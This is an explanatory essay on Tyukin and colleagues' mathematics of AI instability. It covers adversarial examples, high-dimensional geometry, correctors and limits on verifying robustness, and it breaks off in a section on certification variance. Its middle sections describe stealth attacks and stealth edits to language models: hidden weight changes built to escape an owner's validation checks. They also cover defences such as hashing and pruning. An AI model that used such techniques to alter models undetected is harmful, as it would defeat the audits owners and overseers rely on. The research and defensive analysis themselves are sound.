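# Ivan Tyukin's argument that AI systems are inevitably unstable and hard to verify

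## What Tyukin claims, and the geometry behind it

Ivan Tyukin is a mathematician who studies why artificial intelligence (AI) systems that score well on tests can still go wrong after very small changes to their input data or to the systems themselves. He has worked on this question mostly with Desmond Higham at Edinburgh, Alexander Gorban at Leicester, Anders Hansen at Cambridge and Alexander Bastounis at King's College London. They trace these failures to the geometry of data with thousands of values per item and argue that higher accuracy and larger data sets will not eliminate them.

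Tyukin has been Professor of Mathematical Data Science and Modelling at King's College London since February 2022 (King's College London, *Ivan Tyukin*). From January 2021 to December 2025 he held a Turing AI Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The fellowship's stated aim was AI that is "adaptive, resilient, robust, explainable, and certifiable" (UKRI, *Turing AI Fellowship*). A system is robust if its answer stays the same under every change to the input up to a stated size, and a certificate is a proof of this for a given input. Tyukin also heads a laboratory for trustworthy AI at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow (Skoltech, *Ivan Tyukin*). Skoltech (2025) announced a Russian Science Foundation grant of 108 million roubles to set up the laboratory.

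Much of the work from the fellowship concerns the limits of that aim, and Tyukin has also presented the argument in talks. In *The inevitability and typicality of instabilities and fragility in AI*, given in Edinburgh in April 2024, he described models that are extremely sensitive to small changes in their inputs or internal structure, and added that even a perfectly stable model might hide such fragility. In *The challenge of building stable, accurate and robust data-driven AI* (Tyukin, 2024), given at the Steklov Institute in Moscow that September, he argued that for a large family of tasks, computing and verifying a network's stability and accuracy is extremely hard. He proposed letting networks adapt over time as a possible solution.

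The thesis comes apart into four claims.

1. Accurate classifiers (systems that sort inputs into classes) often have inputs at which a very small change flips the answer.
2. Someone can alter a trained model so that its answer on one input changes with no visible effect elsewhere. The alteration may be a repair, called a corrector, or a hostile change, called a stealth attack.
3. Tests of accuracy cannot always tell a stable model from an unstable one.
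4. Certification and regulation must therefore allow for limits on what anyone can guarantee.

These claims have different kinds of support. Experiments showed that small input changes can flip answers, and the mathematics came later to explain it. The claim about testing relies on a theorem from *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023). The theorem holds for specially constructed families of data. The claim about regulation is inferred from the others, so it can be no stronger than they are.

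### A peacock, a scorpion and two definitions

*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, opens with a photograph of a peacock. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network trained on over a million labelled photographs, correctly picks "peacock" out of 1,000 categories. The three then used an algorithm with access to the network's inner workings to search for a change to the pixels that would make the network answer "scorpion". The algorithm found one too faint for a person to see. Two similar attacks produced the answers "Rottweiler" and "toaster".

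The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed very slightly, often invisibly to people, to make an AI system give a different answer. According to the survey, experiments suggest that all convolutional networks (the family of image classifiers that includes SqueezeNet) have this weakness for almost any image, and the photograph was not picked as a favourable case.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, including Tyukin and Higham, measured this in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). They counted how many images in standard collections an attack algorithm could alter so that a network changed its classification. For the three smaller collections, they trained networks to distinguish between two classes, such as two kinds of object, and the figures are medians over those tasks. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made networks that choose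 among 1,000 classes.

| Images | Values per image | Test accuracy | Share the attack flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 99.4% | 53.01% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.51% | 77.00% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 95.80% | 89.96% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 66.52% | 97.07% |

The first claim seems to hold for networks of this kind, though they are now old. The share of vulnerable images also rises with the number of values per image, as the geometrical account would lead us to expect. This is weak evidence on its own, because the collections differ in many other ways, including the number of classes and the networks used. The percentages also don't reflect how large a change each image needed.

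In his slides of 20 May 2025, *О границах верифицируемой устойчивости и надежности Искусственного Интеллекта, построенного на эмпирических данных* (roughly, "On the limits of the verifiable stability and reliability of AI built on empirical data"), Tyukin (2025) distinguished two notions under a heading about apparent and real instability. Let F be a classifier and ‖x − y‖ the distance between inputs x and y.

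- F has a δ-adversarial example at x if some y within distance δ of x gets a different answer, so that F(y) ≠ F(x) and ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ.
- F is unstable at x if such a y exists for every δ > 0, however small.

Under the first definition everything depends on δ. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a δ-adversarial example at every input once δ is large enough, so the finding is worrying only if δ is too small to matter to a person. Under the second, x must sit exactly on the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one answer to another. The peacock is evidence of the first kind only: one small change worked, and nobody showed that ever smaller ones would. (For stored images the strict notion is an idealisation anyway, because pixel values come in fixed steps.)

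Most writers in the field use "instability" more loosely. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, defines it as extreme sensitivity of the output to changes in the input. In Tyukin's broader argument, the word also covers sensitivity to changes in the system itself, so a system is unstable if a very small change to the input or to the model can alter the answer.

### Why so many inputs lie near a boundary

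High dimension causes trouble partly because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Dimension is the number of separate values that describe a data point, so a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has dimension 10,000. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "A" if the total is zero or more and "B" otherwise. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, all the shifts push the total in the same direction. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that the total moves by n × ε × (average size of the weights), where n is the dimension. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight size of 1 and a shift of 0.001 per pixel, the total moves by 10. Whether that changes the answer depends on how far the total was from zero to begin with, which this calculation doesn't establish.

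Concentration of measure, the tendency of random points in high dimension to gather in a thin region, helps with the missing part. The survey illustrates it with a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, whose north pole lies on the first coordinate axis. Suppose points with x₁ > 0 are in class A and points with x₁ < 0 are in class B, so that the equator, where x₁ = 0, separates the classes. If the data are spread evenly over the sphere, how far does a typical point lie from the equator?

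On a sphere of radius 1 the squares of the coordinates add up to 1:

x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = 1.

No coordinate is special when the points are evenly spread, so each square has the same average, and that average must be 1/n. Markov's inequality then limits how often x₁² can be much larger than its average. For any quantity that is never negative, the chance that it reaches a level a is at most its average divided by a; if more of the points reached that level, they alone would pull the average up too far. Hence

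P(x₁² ≥ a) ≤ 1/(na).

Setting a = 1/√n and taking square roots gives

P(|x₁| ≥ 1/n^(1/4)) ≤ 1/√n.

For n = 10,000, the square root of n is 100 and the fourth root is 10, so at least 99% of the points lie less than 0.1 from the plane that divides the classes. That is a short distance, since two random points on such a sphere are usually about 1.4 apart. On an ordinary globe, where n = 3, only 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equatorial plane.

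Markov's inequality also gives a loose bound. Sutton and colleagues analyse a closely related example, in which the classes fill the two halves of a solid ball. They bound the share of points further than δ from the dividing plane by (1 − δ²)^(n/2), which for δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000 is fewer than 2 points in 10²².

A different classifier would not help much, because any other way of cutting the sphere into equal halves leaves at least as many points within a given distance of the cut as the equator does. Results of this type, known as isoperimetric inequalities, underlie several theorems in the survey, including one by Shafahi and colleagues that covers classifiers of any design.

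### What the sphere leaves out

The example defines the classes by hemisphere, so when a point on the sphere crosses the equator, its true class changes and a classifier that now answers "B" is right. The altered photograph still shows a peacock, so the network is wrong about it. The example therefore explains why many inputs lie near a boundary, but not why a network's boundary runs between two pictures that people cannot tell apart.

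The example also assumes that the classes touch. Even then, almost no point is unstable in the strict sense of the 2025 slides, because a random point has zero probability of falling exactly on the equator, though nearly every point has a δ-adversarial example for δ = 0.1. Real classes may have a gap between them. Sutton and colleagues model this by moving the two half-balls apart, so that each is at least ε from a boundary midway between them. No change smaller than ε can then flip any point. For δ larger than ε, concentration limits the share of points that no change of size δ can flip to at most (1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2). The gap therefore protects the data only if it is wide compared with the changes that are a concern. With ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, every point withstands changes below 0.05, but a change of 0.08 in the right direction flips almost 99% of them.

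Then there is the even spread of the data, which seems to me the assumption that carries the most weight.

The data need not be spread exactly evenly. In a related model with two overlapping balls, Sutton and colleagues let the data be up to A times denser in places than it would be if spread evenly, and their bound on the exceptions grows only in proportion to A. When exceptions are as rare as 1 in 10²², a factor of a million makes no practical difference. But the theorem fails for data confined to a thin surface inside the larger space, where the density has no upper limit.

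Most random grids of pixels look like static, and Higham notes that natural images may occupy a region of far lower dimension than the pixel count implies. If images of 10,000 pixels varied in only 16 independent ways, the Markov bound for a distance of 0.1 would be 1/(16 × 0.01), or 6.25. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound would be uninformative.

### "Inevitable" under stated assumptions

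In the titles of these talks and papers, "inevitable" always means that instabilities must exist under a theorem's stated assumptions. Bastounis and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether anyone could compute the damaging change in practice. They compare a dozen theorems, which differ widely in the classifiers, data and measures of size they cover. Several cover any classifier but need random data of a particular kind. Another covers networks with random weights, a case that Bastounis and colleagues call somewhat artificial. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that every accurate network of a fixed size is vulnerable on certain data, but that a larger network exists that is both accurate and stable.

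Higham concludes that designers who want to get around an inevitability result must make at least one of its assumptions false. For the high-dimensional theorems, he suggests estimating, and if necessary reducing, the intrinsic dimension of the inputs and of the network's layers. Intrinsic dimension measures how easily one can separate random pairs of data points, and it is often far lower than the number of values in each point. Lowering it would remove the proof that a system must be vulnerable, but a designer would still need a separate proof that the system is safe. Bastounis and colleagues concede that a gap remains between the theorems and practical computation, and they claim only that current theory offers a plausible high-level explanation of weaknesses that experiments had already found.

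## Why the same geometry makes AI easy to correct and easy to subvert

Research on stealth attacks grew out of research on correcting AI systems. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) and the papers that followed it dealt with how to fix a mistake in a large trained system immediately without damaging what the system already does well. Retraining is slow and may introduce new errors, so Gorban, Tyukin and their colleagues proposed attaching a corrector to the existing system. *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021) describes the corrector's two parts: a classifier that picks out the situations where the system is likely to err, and a new decision for those situations.

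Everything then depends on whether a simple classifier can tell one error apart from, say, a million inputs that the system handles correctly.

### Separating one point from millions of others

Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, call a set of points linearly separable if, for every point x in the set, some weighted sum of the coordinates is larger at x than at any other point. A flat cut can then separate x from the rest, so x is a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the set. Random points in the plane rarely have this property. If a thousand are scattered over a disc, most lie inside the hull, where no straight line can separate one from all the others.

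The opposite happens in high dimension. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of 3 million random points in a 50-dimensional ball, which are all corners of their convex hull with probability above 0.99.

A short calculation shows why. Let the ball have radius 1 and its centre at the origin, and write x·y for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. To isolate x, give every point z the score x·z. This works against another point y if x·y is smaller than x·x. It fails only if x lies in the smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to y. That ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the volume of the large one. When y is random too, the average share is half of that:

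P(x·y ≥ x·x) = 1/2^(n+1).

For n = 50 this is about 1 in 2.25 × 10¹⁵. Three million points form about 9 × 10¹² ordered pairs, so the chance that any pair fails is at most 9 × 10¹² divided by 2.25 × 10¹⁵, or 0.004. Gorban and Tyukin's 2017 estimate was rougher and required 100 dimensions for 2.7 million points. The sharper reasoning comes from *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018), which they wrote with three colleagues.

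A corrector needs less than this, because it only has to separate the error from the other points. If the error is a random point in an n-dimensional ball and the other M points are anywhere in the ball, the chance that the separation fails is at most M/2ⁿ. With a billion other points in 50 dimensions, that is below one in a million.

These numbers apply to data spread evenly over a ball, and other distributions give very different ones. According to *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020), the guarantee in 50 dimensions covers 4.7 million points spread evenly over a ball but only 11,578 spread evenly over a cube. In both cases, the number grows exponentially with dimension. The 2018 paper extends the theorems to uneven data under a condition called smeared absolute continuity, which roughly means that no small region holds too large a share of the data. Real data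 may not meet this condition, for the same reason that natural images may not meet the assumptions of the sphere example.

### From a flat cut to a single neuron

An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and subtracts a threshold. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero unless the result is positive. Suppose some weighted sum is larger for an input the network gets wrong than for every other known input. A neuron with those weights, and a threshold between that sum and the next largest, will fire on the error and output zero on the rest. Adding it to the network can therefore correct the error without changing the other known answers. Finding the weights takes one calculation and no retraining.

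The cut usually takes place in feature space, where each point is the list of numbers a network uses internally to represent an input. The n in the theorems is then the dimension of this space. If one neuron can't isolate a point, two in sequence may. Gorban and Tyukin calculate that in 100 dimensions, the probability that a pair of neurons would fail to isolate a random point from 2.74 million others is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

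The neuron is certain to stay silent only on the inputs that the owner compared with the error. For new inputs, the probability that it stays silent again depends on the assumptions about the data. A corrector this selective also does little for similar mistakes. If a model answers a question incorrectly, the repair may not work when the same question is worded differently.

The geometry is the same whether the new answer is better or worse than the old one. A person with access to a model could therefore use the same selectivity for a stealth attack. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) introduced the term in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

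### What a million test inputs can miss

Suppose an owner or auditor keeps a secret validation set, a finite collection of M inputs on which they compare the model's answers with the ones it ought to give. The 2020 paper asks how likely a hostile change is to escape this check when the attacker knows nothing about the set except an upper limit on its size. The answer is the corrector's bound again. The change escapes all M inputs with probability at least

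1 − M/(2γ)ⁿ,

where γ is a number below 1 that sets how clear a margin separates the affected input from the checked ones. As γ approaches 1, the bound approaches the simpler 1 − M/2ⁿ. For a million checked inputs it gives the following.

| Dimension n | Limit of the bound, 1 − M/2ⁿ | Bound with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | no guarantee |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 50 | all but 1 | all but 1 |

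The 5% figure at n = 20 gives an auditor little reassurance because it is a minimum, and the change may escape detection far more often. The table does show how fast the auditor's task grows, since each extra dimension doubles the number of inputs that must be checked before the guarantee no longer holds. At n = 50 that number is about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years at a million checks a second.

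Choosing the test inputs more cleverly does not help within the theorem, because the bound holds for any M points in the ball. But the theorem assumes that the internal representation of the affected input is drawn uniformly at random from a ball that also contains the representations of all the test inputs. This is a strong assumption, because a trained network may be unable to produce most points of such a ball from any real input, and an attacker would presumably care more about a particular input than a random one.

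In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021, published in a journal in 2023), Tyukin, Higham and colleagues prove that a stealth attack's probability of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1 in any fixed dimension. The proof assumes that the attacker can control the internal representation of the affected input with unlimited precision and that the altered weights can be arbitrarily large. High dimension makes the attacker's task easier, but under these assumptions the attack can succeed without it, so low dimension does not give the protection it once seemed to offer.

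The guarantee depends heavily on precision. In an example with 200 dimensions and 2,500 checked inputs, the guaranteed probability is 0.956 when the relative error is 1%. It falls to 0.105 at 5%, and at 10% there is no guarantee. Another theorem in the paper gives a guaranteed probability of 0.886 at 10%, but only if the validation inputs are themselves random and not too concentrated.

Experiments on small image networks gave similar results. On a network that sorts small colour photographs, 13 of 20 attempted changes left the answers on all 1,000 secret check images unchanged. The network had 128 features at the relevant point, but only about 9 were active for a typical image, so these changes succeeded in an effectively low-dimensional setting. On networks that read handwritten digits, all 20 attempts succeeded against 2,475 check images. Twenty attempts is a small sample, and both tasks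 were easy even in 2021. Still, the results show that the effect does not depend on the data being perfectly evenly spread.

### Intrinsic dimension and the editing of language models

In the theorem of 2020, n is the number of values in a feature vector. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, use intrinsic dimension instead and give it an exact definition. Draw two random data points x and y, and let P be the probability that the test above fails to separate them. The intrinsic dimension is then

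n = −1 − log₂ P.

The definition reverses the earlier calculation. For points spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, P is 1/2^(d+1), so n equals d. If 1 random pair in 2,048 fails the test, n is 10, even if each point has thousands of values. If every pair fails, n is −1, the lowest possible value.

Sutton and colleagues apply this to edits that change a language model's response to one prompt, the text that a user enters. The danger for anyone making a repair is that some other prompt also sets off the edit. They prove that a random prompt does so with probability at most

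2^(−(1+n)/2),

where n is the intrinsic dimension of the model's features for prompts of that kind, measured with a small allowance for how close a prompt must come. At n = 20 the bound is about 0.0007, or 1 in 1,400.

The exponent is divided by 2 because the bound comes from taking a square root. Two prompts that both set off the same edit must have representations close to each other, so they count as a pair that fails the separation test. If a single prompt sets off the edit with probability q, two independent prompts both do so with probability q², which cannot exceed P. So q is at most the square root of P, which is the bound above.

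The guarantee is weaker over large numbers of prompts. At n = 20, the theorem allows a million random prompts to set off the edit up to about 690 times. To guarantee with 99% probability that none of them does, n would have to be about 53. A value that high is difficult to estimate from data. Sutton and colleagues plotted intrinsic dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 400 million ordered pairs, too few to give a finite estimate above roughly 28.

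In practice, the edits did better than the bound guarantees. Sutton and colleagues tested them on Llama 3 8b, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4b, three openly available language models from 2024 or earlier. They took prompts from two collections of factual statements and questions and treated every answer that differed from the expected one as an error to correct. They made 1,000 corrections from each collection, one at a time. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the collection triggered a correction. In early layers, it was harder to find a change that produced the right answer.

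They also corrected 1,000 or 4,000 errors at once by inserting an extra block into the model. Again the corrections rarely interfered with other prompts or with one another, except in the early layers of Mamba, where the measured intrinsic dimension was low. They included only corrections that had already worked in isolation, so the test measured interference, not how many errors can be fixed. Intrinsic dimension peaked about halfway through the models, which is also where edits worked best.

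Sutton and colleagues conclude that a model that is easier to edit is also more vulnerable to stealth attacks. This follows directly when intrinsic dimension is high, because the theorem applies equally to corrections and hostile edits. The converse is less certain, because a low intrinsic dimension removes the guarantee that an edit will go unnoticed but doesn't prove that tests will find it. The early layers of Mamba suggest that low values do make edits less selective, but Mamba is only one model. Training shapes a model's features and therefore their intrinsic dimension, so each new model needs its own measurement.

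### Access, hashing and other defences

The "inevitability" in the 2021 paper's title applies only once an attacker has write access, the ability to change the model's code or weights. An ordinary user who can only send inputs cannot carry out a stealth attack. Tyukin and colleagues have in mind a disgruntled member of a development team, an outside firm that does the training, or someone who passes on altered copies of a public model. Ordinary security measures fully prevent the attack if they keep such people from gaining write access.

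The theorems also limit only checks that run a finite set of inputs and look at the answers. An owner can still compare the model itself with a trusted copy, usually by using a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. With a good hash function, altering a single weight gives a different code, so an owner who stored the original code can detect the change without knowing which input it affects. This works whatever the dimension of the feature space. Tyukin and colleagues recommend fast hashing that runs alongside the model in use.

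Hashing needs a trusted original. If someone altered the model before the owner computed the first code, later codes will match the first and the comparison will not reveal the alteration. A legitimate update also changes the code, so the comparison cannot show whether a harmful change came with it.

For those cases, Tyukin and colleagues suggest changing the model so that it gives attackers fewer opportunities. One way is pruning, which removes neurons that contribute little. Pruning might let the owner delete a hostile change without finding it, though the paper does not test it as a cure for models that are already compromised. In one 128-neuron layer of the photograph network, the experimenters found 85 neurons that they could each remove on its own without changing any answer on the validation set.

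They also suggest replacing wide layers with narrower ones in a deeper network that computes the same thing. Their own results give this mixed support. When they reduced the dimension of the features in the digit networks, successful attacks fell from 20 in 20 to 10 in 20, but changing one setting of the attack brought them back to 20 in 20. Narrowing the relevant layer also didn't eliminate redundancy. The least important neuron was dispensable in over 90% of the trained networks when the layer had 400 neurons, and in over 60% when it had only 10.

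Another proposal is to increase the amount of computation an attack requires, though Tyukin and colleagues admit this may not always stop a determined attacker. Under the 2024 theorem, lowering the dimension also weakens the guarantee that an owner's legitimate correction will leave the model's other answers unchanged.

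## Why good test results may not show that a model is stable

A stealth attack requires someone who can change the model, but Tyukin and his colleagues argue that ordinary training can also produce a model that passes every accuracy test and is still unstable. Their theorem builds on work by Hansen, who reached two easily confused results, one about which networks exist and one about which networks an algorithm can compute.

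### Two results by Hansen and his co-authors

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) explains why, on certain data, an accurate network with a fixed number of layers and of neurons in each layer must be unstable, while a larger network need not be. The smaller network relies on a feature that matches the right answers in the data but is itself unstable.

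Their theorem applies only when the data outgrow the network. To guarantee q unstable points, it needs at least

C × [q × (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × …]^(3/2)

data points, where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers and C is an unspecified constant. For q = 1 and 100 neurons per layer, that is about 1,000 × C with one hidden layer, a million × C with two and a billion × C with three. For deep networks the requirement soon exceeds any real data set, unless C is tiny.

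Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that more training data will not fix the instability and can make it worse. The guaranteed number of unstable points rises more slowly than the amount of data, so their guaranteed share falls. With 1,000 times as much data, the guaranteed number is only 100 times as large.

In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022), Colbrook, Antun and Hansen ask whether any training algorithm can find a good network when one exists. They study image reconstruction rather than classification. A medical scanner, for example, may take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, and the network is used to reconstruct the full image from them.

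The preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* shows that there are well-behaved problems for which an accurate network exists, but no algorithm can compute one that is correct to three digits with a probability above 1/2. An algorithm can reach two digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough. Reaching one digit takes a single training example. The same pattern holds for any larger number of digits. This happens because a computer receives only approximations, however fine, of the numbers that define the problem.

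Colbrook and his co-authors also show that, under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging, they can compute networks that are provably stable and accurate. In announcing the work, the University of Cambridge reported the researchers' view that not all AI is inherently flawed.

### Two networks with perfect scores

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, by Hansen, Tyukin, Higham and five colleagues, addresses testing, which neither earlier result covers. Its proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions.

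In two dimensions, the four corners of a square lie on a circle of radius 1. Class 1 inputs occur only at the corners, and class 0 inputs occur only on parts of the circle some distance from any corner, so the classes never come close to each other. In n dimensions, the square becomes a cube with 2ⁿ corners, and half of all inputs fall on those corners.

A network that outputs "1" for every point inside the cube or on its surface and "0" for every point outside makes no errors on any data from this source, in training or afterwards. But every class 1 input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so any step outwards, however small, changes the output. These inputs are unstable even in the strict sense used in Tyukin's 2025 slides.

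A large data set will almost certainly contain many such points, because each input has an even chance of belonging to class 1. A standard inequality for independent draws shows that the chance of fewer than (1/2 − q)M of M inputs belonging to class 1 is at most e^(−2q²M). For M = 10,000 and q = 0.05, this limit is about 2 in 10²². At least 4,500 of the 10,000 inputs are therefore almost certainly unstable, even though the network classifies all of them correctly.

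A second network of the same architecture draws a slightly larger cube. It also makes no errors, and it is robust because the corners now have some room around them. Training usually minimises a loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from the correct ones. Both networks have zero loss on every possible data set from this source, so neither the loss nor an accuracy test can distinguish them.

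By the theorem, the weights and thresholds of the two networks can also be as close as one likes, but scaling alone can achieve this. The final step of each network checks only whether a total is negative, so multiplying everything before that step by a tiny positive factor changes no answers. The gap between the two networks shrinks by the same factor, but if one network's cube is 5% wider, its thresholds remain 5% larger than the other's, however small the numbers become.

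### A clean audit and a hidden fault

The last part of the theorem concerns the robust network. Suppose the data source is slightly different, and k of the 2ⁿ corners lie further out, exactly on the surface of the larger cube. The network is unstable at those k points and robust at all other inputs. Each corner comes up with probability 1/2^(n+1), so the chance that M inputs include none of the k is

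(1 − k/2^(n+1))^M.

With n = 20 and k = 1, the faulty corner comes up about once in 2.1 million inputs. An auditor who checks 100,000 inputs, each for both accuracy and robustness, has about a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The formula is standard sampling statistics and holds for any fault that affects a fixed share of inputs. After 100,000 clean checks, an auditor can say with 95% confidence, and in this case correctly, that the share is below about 3 in 100,000, but can't say that it is zero. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues infer that certifying such a model would take a number of inputs that grows exponentially with dimension. That is right if the aim is to find the last faulty corner, but with k fixed, the share of faulty inputs shrinks at the same rate as the number of checks needed to find one grows.

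Whether such a rare fault matters depends on how people use the system. The faulty corner would come up about once in six years at 1,000 inputs a day, but nearly 500 times a day at a billion. When it does come up, the network still answers correctly unless something also disturbs the input, though almost any disturbance at a corner is enough to cause an error. An attacker who can choose the input doesn't have to wait for it to come up by chance, but the theorem doesn't establish how hard it would be to find the right input.

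### Why regularisation fails and what adversarial training costs

Regularisation means adding a penalty during training, usually one that favours small weights or an output that changes slowly as the input changes. It does nothing to remedy instability in this construction, for the same reason that the two networks looked so close. Dividing everything before the final step by a million makes the output change a million times more slowly, but its sign still changes at exactly the same places. The unstable network can therefore satisfy the penalty as well as the robust one.

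Adversarial training addresses the problem by adding altered copies of each training example, chosen to make the network fail, and requiring the original answer for all of them. The unstable network now makes errors, so its loss is higher than that of the stable one. Being sure that the trained network is stable would require checking every point in a small ball around each example, which Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues say could be overwhelming in high dimensions.

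Under the 2021 theorem, no network of the given size is both accurate and stable, so Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that adversarial training must reduce accuracy whenever it increases stability. In the 2023 construction, however, a network of the same size has both properties, and the only drawback is the added computation.

### What the construction assumes

The theorem covers an "uncountably large family" of data distributions. This means the family is too large to list, but it need not include most distributions. The points on a line are also uncountable, yet they cover none of the plane's area. In the family used to prove the first claim, the distributions differ only in how class 0 is spread. Class 1 always sits at the corners, and nobody has shown that real data look like this.

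The theorem proves that an unstable network exists and that the loss does not penalize its instability. It does not predict that training will pick this network. A method that placed the boundary midway between the two classes would avoid it, at least when the sample represents both classes well.

The instability is also easy to detect. At a corner of the cube, n flat faces meet and divide a small ball around the corner into 2ⁿ equal pieces, only one of which lies inside the cube. A small random change therefore flips the answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. For n = 20, it fails to flip the answer only about once in a million tries. An auditor who repeated each test with a little random noise would immediately see the 4,500 unstable points. That part of the theorem shows a limit of accuracy tests, which an auditor can address by testing stability as well.

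### Why noise misses the instability of real networks

Real image networks behave in the opposite way. Sutton and colleagues took the images whose predicted label an attack algorithm could flip and measured the smallest successful change it found for each. They then tried 2,000 random changes per image, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large as that smallest change. The table gives the share of these images for which at least one random change flipped the label.

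| Images | Up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

A targeted change moves the input straight towards the boundary. A random change of length δ spreads over n directions, so it typically moves the input only about δ/√n towards the boundary. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and its square root is about 55, so noise five times as long as the targeted change typically moves the input less than a tenth as far towards the boundary.

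Sutton and colleagues turn this into a theorem for a flat boundary at distance ε. A random point in a ball of radius δ around the input falls on the other side with probability at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 and noise up to five times the size of the targeted change, the theorem gives less than 1 chance in 10²⁴ that any of 2,000 attempts succeeds. In the experiment, 2.57% of the images flipped. Noise rarely succeeded, as the theorem predicts, but it did so far more often than predicted. Real decision boundaries presumably curve over such distances, or the attack algorithm missed smaller changes that would have worked.

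A gap between the classes makes random noise less likely to reveal the instability. In the half-ball model described earlier, with radius 1 and no gap, noise of size up to 1 flips at least 12% of answers, however high the dimension. With the earlier gap of 0.05 on each side and 10,000 dimensions, the same noise flips fewer than 1 in a million answers, but a targeted change of 0.08 still flips almost all answers.

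This result supports Tyukin's position more strongly than the 2023 theorem does, because the instability can go undetected in a test of stability as well as in a test of accuracy. It also limits the value of a simple defence, which is to add random noise to the training images. When Sutton and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, the networks lost a good deal of accuracy and remained about as easy to attack. But the result applies only to random tests. The attack algorithm easily found the weak points of most images, and an auditor can run the same algorithm.

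### Whether data can be concentrated enough

The theorems about targeted changes raise again the question of how evenly data are spread. Tyukin and colleagues gave an explicit condition in their 2020 paper. Consider a class A and a ball of radius r in the space where the classifier makes its decision. Suppose that

- a share ν of the class's data lies in the ball and receives the answer A;
- the data are nowhere in the ball more than C times as dense as they would be if spread evenly over it;
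- every point on the ball's surface has a point with a different answer within a distance Δ.

Then a random input has an adversarial example within distance ε + Δ with probability at least

P(A) × [ν − C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ],

where P(A) is the probability of class A. The bracket has to be positive for the theorem to guarantee anything. With ν = 0.5, C = 1,000 and ε equal to 5% of r, that takes 149 dimensions. If C is a million, it takes 283. Moderate clustering only postpones the result. But if C itself grows by 5.3% or more with every added dimension, the bracket never becomes positive. Tyukin and colleagues accept this, and name concentrated data as one of two ways to be robust, the other being low dimension.

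Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that the impossibility results may be too general for natural data, since people classify images quite robustly. They prove that a robust classifier requires concentrated data. If a classifier withstands changes of size ε on nearly all data, then nearly all the data of at least one class must lie within at most e^(−nε) of the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class, where n is the number of values in each input. For images with 3,072 values, scaled to fit a ball of radius 1, and ε = 0.1, that share is less than 1 part in 10¹³³.

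That is an extreme requirement, but low-dimensional data can meet it because, like a thin sheet, it fills almost none of the space around it. Pal and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in its own small region and these regions are well separated. The separation matters because two classes could otherwise be concentrated in the same region.

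The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Pal and colleagues say their work does not invalidate the earlier theorems, which apply to data that are spread out. It is still unclear how concentrated real data are. The robustness of human vision suggests that natural images are concentrated, but this evidence is indirect and of little use for judging other kinds of data.

If images are as concentrated as Pal and colleagues suppose, the geometry of the data does not force networks to be vulnerable. The network still classified the peacock as a scorpion, so the fault would lie with training, which fails to find a robust classifier that exists. This objection does not undermine the 2023 theorem. Its data lie on corners and parts of a sphere, which have no volume, and a robust network does exist for them, but the loss does not favour it.

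### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

Real networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how much robustness can be proven. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. All reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao used a verification program to look for proofs of robustness at 100 test inputs. For one size of change to the input, the program found proofs for 54.3% of inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

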